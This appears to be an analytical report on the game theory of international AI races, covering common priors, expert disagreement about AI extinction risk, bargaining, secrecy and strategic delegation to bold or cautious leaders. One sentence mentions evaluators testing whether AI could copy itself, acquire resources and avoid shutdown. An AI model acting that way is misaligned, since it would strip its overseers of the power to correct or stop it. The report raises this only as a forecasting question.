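Economists let people have different tastes without asking them to justify the difference. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why they don't treat probabilities the same way. In Savage's theory, which most economists accept, a person's choices reveal both a utility function and a set of probabilities, and the theory doesn't require either to match anyone else's.

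Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, criticizes the idea of a prior stage, a time before either side had any information. A common prior is supposed to be what both sides believed at that stage, but no government has ever been in that position. Gul argues that if the prior is only a mathematical device for describing current beliefs, the prior stage has no meaning, and it is unclear what assuming a common prior amounts to. If the stage is meant literally, Gul thinks the assumption goes beyond anything in the Bayesian view.

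*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) summarises Aumann's reply that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. This requires only that A would believe what B believes if A had seen everything B has seen and nothing else. There need not have been a time when neither had any information.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) also answers the complaint about the prior stage by restating the assumption in terms of present beliefs. Roughly, two people have a common prior if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that both expect to win. This gives the assumption a clear meaning but doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it.

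Hanson offers a different argument for common priors. Suppose B learns that its optimism comes from its national history, and that with A's history it would have had A's prior. If B also thinks these histories have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, it has no good reason to prefer its own prior. Hanson proves that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. But B may well think it learned something true about technology from its own history, and A may think the same. They would then disagree about the origins of their priors as well as about AI.

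Aumann's principle is appealing when there is a clear standard for what the evidence supports, as with draws from an urn, but much less convincing when the evidence is a few laboratory tests and some arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Still, *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that dropping the principle, and so allowing different priors, doesn't mean that "anything can happen".

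### Reading the same papers

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have mostly read the same papers, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If they shared a common prior, they would need a great deal of private information to disagree this much. They may instead interpret the same evidence differently.

Suppose A and B both think an AI system is 50% likely to be dangerous, and it passes a safety test that a safe system would always pass (again this report's own working). B thinks a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, so B's estimate falls to 17%. A thinks a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, so A's estimate stays at 50%. If the system passes a second, independent test, B's estimate falls to 4% and A's is still 50%. A and B started with the same estimate and saw the same results, but they now disagree because they had different beliefs about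 how good the tests are. Those beliefs are part of their priors, so their priors differed from the start.

Rivals who disagree about the risk of a catastrophe that would happen only once can't settle the dispute by checking thousands of past forecasts, as weather forecasters could. Even unlimited evidence may not be enough. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) studies two people with different priors who see the same endless series of signals. They eventually agree if both are certain how to interpret the signals, but even slight uncertainty about this can leave them in substantial disagreement forever.

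### What a calm rival means

The source of the disagreement can determine whether there is a race. Suppose A puts all three risks at 50% and B puts them at 6% (this report's own working). Both may have started at 20% and then each run a secret study that is right 80% of the time, with A's result alarming and B's reassuring. Alternatively, there may be no secret studies, and the two sides have different priors.

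| | Common prior, different evidence | Different priors, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate after hearing B's | 20% | 50% |
| B's estimate after hearing A's | 20% | 6% |
| Equilibrium | Both pause or both race | Both race |

If the rivals share a common prior, the two studies cancel out once each side hears the other's estimate of catastrophe risk. A lowers its estimate and B raises its own, which makes a mutual pause possible. If their priors differ, both sides keep their original estimates, however often they exchange them. B then races whatever A does, so A races too.

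Whether A and B have a common prior also affects what A can learn from B's decision to race. Suppose A sees B start to race without announcing anything. If they have a common prior, and B would have held back after an alarming study, A can infer that B's study was reassuring, so A's estimate falls from 50% to 20%. If their priors differ, A learns only that B is an optimist, and A's estimate stays at 50%.

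This changes A's choice if sabotaging B's project would lose A 30, as in the earlier example. If A puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, it expects to lose 50 by racing, so it prefers sabotage. If A puts the risk at 20%, it expects to lose only 20 by racing, so it leaves B's project alone and races too. B's decision to race therefore reassures A if they have a common prior, but leads A to sabotage B's project if their priors differ. If B would have raced whatever its study found, its racing is no evidence about the danger, even with a common prior.

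### Debates between forecasters

Two exercises have tested whether people with high and low estimates of AI risk converge when they exchange arguments. One of them, a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

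Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore chose 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" people, nine of them superforecasters, and had them debate for eight weeks in 2023. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median skeptic 80. In regular one-to-one video calls, participants summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds.

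The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited new events rather than arguments, saying that governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

The remaining gap is enormous. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A state that put its own risk at 0.12% would keep to a mutual pause only if it thought catastrophe was over 830 times as bad as winning is good, while at 20% a ratio of just over 4 would be enough. (Both calculations are this report's own.)

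Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The gap looks much more like a difference in priors than in information. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. The skeptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

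Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation for the lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts. They think it would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will embarrass them soon. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's forecasts of it, so the estimates weren't common knowledge either. Whichever explanation is right, A probably won't change B's estimate much by talking to B.

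Governments might revise their risk estimates more than these forecasters did, because they may have secret test results to exchange, or less, because they want to win the race and have reason to doubt what a rival tells them.

### How to tell the two cases apart

Asking each side what it believes, and what it thinks the other believes, can't settle whether they have a common prior. As long as both consider the same states possible, any finite number of such answers is consistent with a common prior.

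When rivals with a common prior exchange estimates, A can't openly expect B's next answer to be lower, on average, than its own. In the ten-state example, once A has said 50%, B has a three in four chance of answering 33% and a one in four chance of answering 100%, which averages 50%. If both camps of forecasters openly expect the skeptics to give a far lower number tomorrow, they aren't reasoning from a common prior.

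Bets are another possible test, since two Bayesians with a common prior wouldn't both take a bet after hearing each other's terms. But nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, and bets on earlier events help only if the two sides disagree about them. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI. Many of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them overall, so neither had much reason to defer to the other.

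Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. If so, participants were treating opinions within their own group as evidence, much as Aumann's theorem requires, but giving little weight to the other group's opinions.

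## Optimism, hidden information and the terms of a deal

Two governments that never agree about how dangerous AI is may still be able to agree on terms for not racing. If each expects to lose something by racing, there ought to be a deal that both prefer. Fearon (1995) raised the same puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In one example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from such a deal, as well as what each had to gain by fighting.

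### The bargaining range

Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer any deal that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B

This is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, or here to racing.

In an AI race, the prize might be the benefits of advanced AI, and a deal might deliver them through slower, safer development. (This example and the calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.) Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side expects to win a race with probability 0.5, and the danger of catastrophe lowers the expected value of racing by 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B. This would be roughly the case if A put a 4% chance on a catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good, and B put a 0.5% chance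 on it. Racing is then worth 0.10 to A and 0.45 to B, so both sides do at least as well under a deal that gives A anywhere from 0.10 to 0.55 of the prize. The deal is worth 0.45 more in total than racing, and splitting that gain evenly gives A 0.325 and B 0.675.

If A were as calm as B, the range would be only 0.45 to 0.55, and splitting it evenly would give A half the prize. A's fear makes a deal easier to find by lowering the least A will accept to 0.10, but every deal this adds gives A less than 0.45. B will still concede at most 0.55, because that limit depends on B's fear, not A's. If B could make a single final offer, A would get barely more than 0.10.

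Optimism about winning can eliminate the range of possible deals. If each side expects to win with probability 0.8, racing is worth 0.40 to A and 0.75 to B. Together they would need at least 1.15 from a prize of 1, so no deal exists. In general, a deal requires that the sum of the two sides' estimated chances of winning exceed 1 by less than their combined costs of racing. Here the excess is 0.6 and the combined costs are 0.45.

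A deal exists however much the two sides disagree about the danger, as long as at least one expects some cost and neither is too sure of winning. This is because the range of possible deals depends on the sum of their expected costs. A's fear therefore leaves room for some overconfidence. If each side expects to win with probability 0.7, a deal can still give A a share between 0.30 and 0.35. If A expected as little cost as B, no deal would be possible once each side put its chance of winning above 0.55.

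### Paying a rival to pause

B has even more leverage when A would stay out of the race anyway. In the earlier game of chicken, A expected −14.5 if it paused while B raced, and B expected 8.9. A mutual pause is worth 0 to each, so A would pay up to 14.5 for one and B would accept no less than 8.9. If they split the difference, A pays 11.7, more than the 10 B would gain by winning safely. A pays this much because the deal spares it both defeat and the danger from B's AI.

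Without any danger, A would pay at most 10 to avoid losing and B would want at least 10 to give up winning, so there would be nothing to bargain over. (All this assumes that a payment benefits B as much as it costs A.)

A may even pay for a pause that B also wants. Suppose A puts all three risks at 20% and B puts them at 5%. Without a deal, both race, and A expects −20 while B expects −5. Both would do better under a mutual pause, but B would gain 4.5 by breaking it and racing alone. If A pays in instalments that stop as soon as B races, pausing becomes B's best choice once the payments total more than 4.5. To split the gains from the pause evenly, A would pay 7.5.

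Payments could be chips, trade concessions or a share of AI revenues. Fearon points out that states have often settled disputes this way. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But paying a state not to race also rewards it for being able to race, so B has a reason to build up its AI programme before the talks begin.

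### Why a deal that both want can fail

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal in the bargaining range, and a third that is logically possible but weaker.

One reason states may fail to reach a deal is that they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose B makes a final offer without knowing whether A's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.4 or 0.05. A frightened A (0.4) would accept 0.10, but a calm A (0.05) would insist on 0.45. Offering 0.45 leaves B with 0.55 for certain. Offering 0.10 leaves B with 0.90 if A is frightened, but leads to a race worth 0.45 to B if A is calm. B does better with the low offer if it is more than 22% sure that A is frightened. A calm A may therefore end up in a race because B thought it might be frightened.

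A can't solve this by telling B that it is calm, because a frightened A would say the same. Fearon shows that announcements that don't affect either side's payoffs leave the risk of war unchanged in this kind of bargaining. To be believed, a state has to do something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that may itself make war more likely.

States also hide strengths they would like their rivals to know about. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its forces, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work. An AI developer with a secret training method has the same problem,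 because proving that it is ahead may mean showing its rival how to catch up.

Two states may also be unable to commit to a deal, even when neither is hiding anything. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later. An AI pause has this problem if one side can secretly restart and win before the other responds.

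Suppose whichever side breaks the pause first wins the race with probability 0.7. A needs a share of at least 0.30 to keep the deal and B needs at least 0.65, so A's share has to be between 0.30 and 0.35. If the head start raises that probability to 0.8, no division of the prize keeps both sides to the deal. The arithmetic is the same as for two overconfident rivals, although these rivals agree on all the odds of winning. Better monitoring that cut the probability to 0.6 would widen the range for A's share to between 0.20 and 0.45.

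Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. The advantage seems more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides prefer to war and make other problems harder to solve. Fearon also thinks it farfetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. If that is right, two governments that both want a pause but still race are probably hiding something from each other or able to cheat.

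A shift in power creates another commitment problem. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning a war against B today, at a cost of 0.2, so that attacking is worth 0.30 to it. Once B has advanced AI, A's chance falls to 5% and war is no longer worth fighting for A. B could promise A a share of 0.30 for ever, but after the shift nothing would stop B from taking it back. A may therefore attack now because it expects poor terms in a later peace, even if it does not expect B to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over AI.

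Fearon notes that a rising state may prefer to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. B could do this by handing over chips or sharing its models. But if A fears AI no matter who controls it, A might want B to destroy the chips instead.

The weaker explanation is that the prize can't be divided, perhaps because only one state can control the first superintelligence. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did for construction contracts. A and B could hold a lottery that gave A a 32.5% chance of the whole prize. But the loser would get nothing by accepting the result, while racing would be worth 0.10 to A or 0.45 to B. Unless something bound the loser to the result, the lottery would replace the problem of dividing the prize with a commitment problem.

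### Whether optimism can start a fight

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", as when each side expects to win with probability 0.8. Fearon objects that Blainey attributed such optimism to national moods and evasions of reality, which hardly makes it rational. If the states start from a common prior, a state that sees its rival's confidence should also doubt its own estimate, because the rival's confidence must rest on information the state hasn't seen.

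Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, take this further with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each pays a small cost. If either declines, nothing happens. Considering only her own number, Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, and so would Bob. But if Bob plays only with at least a 4, a 4 can at best tie, so Alice should decline with one. The same reasoning applies to Bob, which leaves only 5s and 6s. A 5 can then at best tie, so both should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only 6s, but two 6s always tie and both players would still pay the cost, so they never play.

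Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for two states with a common prior. The two states' chances of winning, averaged over all the situations in which war occurs, must add up to 1, and so must their average shares of a settlement. Because they must also pay for the war, they can't both do better by fighting than by settling. If both can see that war is about to happen, at least one should therefore prefer to settle.

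The proof assumes that war requires both states to stand firm, and that either state can choose a settlement instead, with the same terms whichever state asks for it. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) replies that this lets a state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the standard model, one state makes a final offer to a rival that may be strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival would win with probability 0.75 and a weak one with probability 0.25, and that war costs each side 0.1. Unless the state is more than 71% sure that its rival is strong, it makes a low offer that only a weak rival would accept. War then occurs only if the state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and its rival is strong enough to refuse it.

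Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this objection. After the refusal, the state knows that its rival is strong and would rather make a better offer, but it can't under the rules of the game. They imagine a hotline that one side would always want to use before the fighting began. Slantchev and Tarar show that if the rival might also be of middling strength, the state may still be too optimistic after one refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also show that if the state can always reopen talks instead of fighting, it never concedes anything, and its rival is stuck with a status quo that it likes less than war.

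The standard model seems closer to an AI race. B can race without A's consent, and A can't obtain a settlement just by pausing, since that may let B win. Fey and Ramsay accept that when one state can start a war alone, war can occur even when only one side is optimistic. They conclude that mutual optimism then explains little about why wars happen. The disagreement is partly about what to call the cause, because both pairs of researchers accept that hidden information can lead to war in the standard model.

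Rivals with different priors could both be optimistic about their chances even after comparing all their evidence. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) models this kind of disagreement about who would win as one of the basic causes of war. Later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, perhaps because a long war leaves less to disagree about. An AI race that ended in decisive victory or catastrophe might leave no later dispute in which the rivals could use what they had learned.

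Fey and Ramsay concede that different priors may make war possible in their own model. They show that a game in which rational players have different priors is equivalent to one in which players share a prior but make mistakes in processing information. But players who make certain mistakes, such as ignoring unpleasant news or failing to notice what an absence of news implies, still don't fight. With the right priors, almost any race can be made to look rational, so anyone who uses different priors to explain a particular race has to show how those priors differ.

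### Hidden capabilities in a technology race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, doubt that such races are best modelled as bargaining over how to divide a reward. The reward may be too large, and shift power too abruptly, for that model to fit, as in Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". They ask instead how much safety each state gives up when no deal is available, and whether states give up more or less when they know each other's capabilities.

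Their model generalises *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. There the highest score always wins, but here state i, with score kᵢ, beats state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2 in score, a state wins 60% of the time if m is 2 and 88% of the time if m is 10. The rest of the model is as before, with x for a state's capability, μ for the maximum capability and η for enmity.

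Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up some safety then buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. The effect of openness is less straightforward. The limiting case where m is infinite shows why. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, its safety level is x / (1 + η), again up to 1. With η at 0.9, this gives:

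| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if public | Chance of disaster if private |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 and 1.15 | 94% | 37% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0% | 50% |

When two strong states know they are equally strong, they abandon nearly all their precautions. If neither knows the other's strength, each thinks it is probably ahead and keeps some precautions. Openness helps when one state is far ahead, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. Under secrecy, the same leader takes unnecessary risks to win because it doesn't know its rival is far behind.

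Openness becomes safer relative to secrecy as races become less decisive. Under openness, both states quickly restore their precautions because cutting corners no longer ensures victory in a close race. Precautions return more slowly under secrecy, because the states that take the most risk are those that think they are weak. With η at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is riskier when decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. The difference fades when decisiveness is very high, and in the limiting case both give an average chance of disaster of about 49%. States that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as those that know only their own.

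Four historical cases illustrate the pattern. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the United States responded to the imagined gap by building quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The public launch of Sputnik revealed a close race and made the United States speed up its satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up. These cases make the model easier to believe, but they are weak evidence for it, because each illustrates a different combination of secrecy and closeness, and the number of missiles a country built is a poor measure of how much safety it gave up.

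In an extension of the model, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds it more chooses less safety against a careless rival than against a careful one, which supports the view that the less fearful side determines how careful both are. In a version where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take less care because each benefits less from its own precautions.

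In the working-paper version, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a technology's development, when luck matters more, and see advantages in secrecy near the end. They also warned in 2023 that hype about language models could make states cut corners unnecessarily, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. If human-level AI is much closer, the race may already be decisive enough for openness to do harm.

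The effect of openness on A and B also depends on whether they can make a deal. Suppose each has had secret successes and so expects to win with probability 0.8. If they published their results and interpreted them the same way, both estimates might return to 0.5, and A's possible share would again run from 0.10 to 0.55. But if the talks then failed, A and B would know they were level, which is when public information is most dangerous.

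## Handing the decision to someone less afraid

In the models so far, the side that fears catastrophe also decides whether to race. A government can instead leave that decision to a minister, a general or a company that is less afraid. Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal, who bears the consequences, appoints an agent with different preferences or beliefs, and gains because the rival responds to the agent rather than the principal.

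Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that it may be rational "to select irrational partners or agents". In one of his examples, the second player to move would get a payoff of only 1, because the first player knows how the second will reply and exploits this. If the second player irrevocably hands its move to an agent who prefers one particular reply whatever happens, the first player has to adapt to that reply, and the second player gets 3 even after paying the agent.

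*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) applied the idea to business. A monopolist would rather share its market with a newcomer than fight a price war, and the newcomer knows this, so it enters. If the monopolist's managers would rather fight, the newcomer stays out, and the owners earn more than they would with managers who cared only about profit.

### Choosing a leader as a game of chicken

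In an example calculated for this report with the usual payoffs, two equally fearful sides each put their own risk and their rival risk at 5% and their joint risk at 30%. One side hands the decision to a bold leader who puts every risk at 1% and therefore races whatever the rival does. The rival can see this and pauses, because it expects −14.5 from pausing and −30 from racing. The side that appointed the leader gets 4.5 by its own estimate, the highest payoff the game offers it.

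The rival can do the same. If the two sides would both pause when neither appoints a bold leader, each side's payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps the decision | Rival appoints a bold leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Side keeps the decision** | 0 | −14.5 |
| **Side appoints a bold leader** | 4.5 | −30 |

Choosing a leader is therefore itself a game of chicken. If the sides choose at the same time, appointing a bold leader is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival does the same is below 22.5%. If both sides appoint bold leaders, each leader expects to lose 1 from the race and would see no reason to stop, while the people they represent expect to lose 30.

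The leader can favor racing without thinking AI is almost harmless. Someone who accepts the 5% figures but puts the joint risk below 14.5% would also race. Someone who agrees with every probability would race too if they put the harm from catastrophe below 38 instead of 100, or the harm from defeat above about 36 instead of 10.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds a similar equivalence for a principal with no rival. A principal who picks an agent with suitably different beliefs can get each option chosen as often as a paid agent, or one with different preferences, would choose it. This is also cheaper than paying the agent if the principal can't impose fines. A government that wants a bold decision-maker may therefore find it easiest to appoint someone who already believes AI is safe.

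But a bold leader doesn't help against a rival who would race anyway. In the earlier game of chicken, where B races whatever A does, appointing one would only lower A's payoff from −14.5 to −30. Appointing a bold leader does the most harm when the rival is fearless, which is also when a frightened government might most want one.

A bold leader doesn't help in the other games either. In a prisoner's dilemma, the government would have raced anyway. The same is true in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* once the AI is valuable enough, and in the region that Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". In a stag hunt, a bold leader prevents a pause that both sides wanted. For example, if both sides put all three risks at 20%, each gets −20 instead of 0.

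### States that choose leaders biased towards war

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) study states that choose their leaders this way. They define a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1, while a general who would gain power from victory has a bias above 1.

In one example, two equally strong countries each have wealth of 100. War costs each of them 10, and the winner also takes 40% of the loser's wealth. A leader wants to attack only if their bias is above 1.5. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased leader's country pays the other 10 to avoid a war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, the countries fight. Jackson and Morelli call this a Hawk-Dove game, or chicken, and conclude that one country will choose a biased leader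 and the other won't.

With these numbers, though, the unbiased country loses 10 whether it pays or fights, so it has no reason not to choose a biased leader too. The conclusion is more convincing if the available bias is 2. By this report's own calculation, the payment is then 5, and the unbiased country would lose twice as much by choosing a biased leader and fighting.

If payments are impossible, citizens in Jackson and Morelli's model always prefer an unbiased leader, because either country can start a war alone and the other has nothing to offer to prevent it. In the AI example, a bold leader helps even without payments, because the rival can give way by pausing.

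Uncertainty can lead a country to choose a leader who may start a war it doesn't want. Suppose one country chooses its leader first, without knowing whether the winner of a war would take 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth. A leader with a bias of 3 gets a payment of 10 in the first case but starts a war in the second. A leader with a bias of 2 gets 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, and never starts a war. By this report's calculation, the more aggressive leader is the better choice if the country is more than 80% sure that the winner would take 40%, even though this means accepting up to a 20% chance of war. A state takes a similar gamble when it chooses a bold leader before it knows how frightened its rival is.

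*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In their version, a country that can choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay. A few years of peace under a bold leader would therefore be weak evidence that the appointment had worked.

### Making the appointment credible

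In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling explains that an agent's instructions strengthen a bargaining position if they are hard to change and the other side can see them. For example, American negotiators can hold firm if a law limits what they may concede and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it. A footnote applies the same logic to traffic. The first driver to become fully and visibly insured gets the right of way, because that driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident and no company will then insure the other driver.

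*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz 1991) finds that a contract the rival can't see cannot serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. In the chicken example, a government that expected its rival to race would want its own leader to pause. If it could secretly order the pause, the rival would have little reason to fear the leader's public reputation. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* adds that firms can almost never prove that they have no secret agreements, and concludes that companies which sell through independent distributors must usually have reasons other than commitment.

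Katz also finds an exception that probably covers most real contracts. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate an agent or share risk may also commit the agent against rivals. Similarly, a government might leave AI decisions to companies because it has too few experts of its own. A rival might find this delegation more convincing than the appointment of a famous optimist, because the government would have delegated even if no rival could observe it.

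The government must also be unable to take the decision back quickly. Once the rival races, the government would rather pause than let its leader race. In the chicken example, the rival will race if it thinks the government is at least 45% likely to overrule its leader in time (this report's own calculation). Appointing a minister the government can quickly dismiss is therefore a weak commitment. Appointing a leader for a fixed term is a stronger one, but the government is stuck with that leader if it has misjudged the rival.

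Schelling also considers two bargainers who commit themselves by letter. Each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, binding them to incompatible positions. Two countries that choose bold leaders in the same year could make the same mistake without either intending a race.

### Appointing someone more cautious

The best agent is sometimes more cautious than the principal. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, find that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners pay managers more for extra output than it adds to profit. This makes the managers aggressive, and rivals produce less in response. When firms with different products compete on price, owners do the opposite, because a less aggressive manager encourages rivals to keep their prices up.

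An AI race can resemble either market. In chicken, one side's determination to race makes the other hold back, so a bold leader can help their own side. In Polborn's model, where the danger depends on whoever has the loosest restrictions, B also chooses tighter restrictions if A restrains itself and can't go back on it. A leader who would refuse to match B whatever happened could make A's restraint binding.

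A cautious leader can also reassure a rival in a stag hunt (again this report's own working). Suppose A puts all three risks at 20% and B puts them at 12%. Both prefer a mutual pause, but each expects the other to race, so both race. A would pause if it were at least 40% sure that B would. If A appoints a leader who puts the risks at 90%, that leader needs to be only about 1% sure that B will pause, so B has much less reason to worry that A will race out of distrust.

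The appointment is risky for A because its new leader may pause while B keeps racing. A would then get −28 instead of the −20 it expected from a race. By its own estimate, A gains from its leader's pause if B is at least 29% likely to follow. If B put all the risks at 5%, it would race anyway and benefit from A's restraint. A cautious leader therefore helps A when its rival is worried but distrustful, and a bold leader helps when the rival would back down.

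People may be less willing to appoint cautious agents than the theory predicts. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants set their agents' incentives before the agents played a game. When competitive behaviour by one agent gave the other a reason to back off, participants chose competitive incentives, as predicted. When cooperation by one agent encouraged the other to cooperate, they didn't choose the predicted cooperative incentives. The agents cooperated more than predicted anyway, which may have made such incentives unnecessary.

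A side can also give its agent conditional instructions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showing that playing through agents can make cooperation an equilibrium even in some games played only once. For example, two sides in a prisoner's dilemma could each order an agent to pause if the rival's agent had the same orders, and otherwise to race. Neither side would gain by changing its orders, because that would replace a mutual pause with a race. But this works only if each side can read the other's real orders and neither agent can ignore its own.

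### Optimism about winning

A leader who is overoptimistic about winning, rather than about safety, can slow a race. *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010) models two firms that spend money on research to become the cheaper producer. A manager who wrongly believes that the firm already has an advantage thinks a little extra research is less likely to decide the winner, and so spends less. Both firms hire overoptimistic managers, which lets them escape a costly race without any agreement. The best degree of overoptimism is highest when luck matters moderately. If luck matters very little, overoptimism is too risky because a rival can almost certainly win by spending slightly more.

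Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, find that overconfidence can earn a financial trader more than rational trading would, because it commits the trader to a more aggressive strategy. In some cases this puts two funds in a prisoner's dilemma, where both hire overconfident managers although they would do better if neither did. Even for ordinary companies, it isn't settled whether owners gain from choosing more or less aggressive managers, since Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, find that owners hire aggressive managers whether firms compete on price or quantity.

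In an AI race, the effect of a leader's confidence probably depends on whether the leader is deciding how fast to go or whether to race at all. A leader who feels safely ahead may see less need to rush. But in an earlier example, a side that gave itself a 70% chance of winning joined a race it would have stayed out of at 50%.

### Selection without a strategy

The best evidence that principals choose agents for their effect on rivals comes from executive pay. In 2006 the United States required listed companies to disclose more about it. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, finds that large firms competing on quantity responded by tying more of their chief executives' pay to revenue, which rewards expansion even when it reduces profit. Their production spending rose and their margins fell. An earlier version, Bloomfield (2018), reports that smaller firms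 and firms competing on price didn't respond this way. These results fit the theory well, because the firms changed their incentives when rivals became able to see them, but they don't show what the boards were thinking.

Schelling reports that supporters of giving nuclear weapons to European governments explicitly argued that it would strengthen deterrence, because those governments might seem more willing than the United States to retaliate. He also sees America's defence treaty with Nationalist China as partly a way to shift the decision to someone whose resolve was less doubtful, though this is only his interpretation.

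Bold leaders often come to power for reasons other than their effect on a rival. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2018), in *Is There a War Party?*, point out that voters may elect right-wing leaders because the public is more hawkish or the world has become more dangerous. In a model of political appointments, Malis (2023) finds that a hawkish leader pursuing other aims may choose independent officials who weaken deterrence. So an appointment can change how a rival behaves even if that wasn't its purpose.

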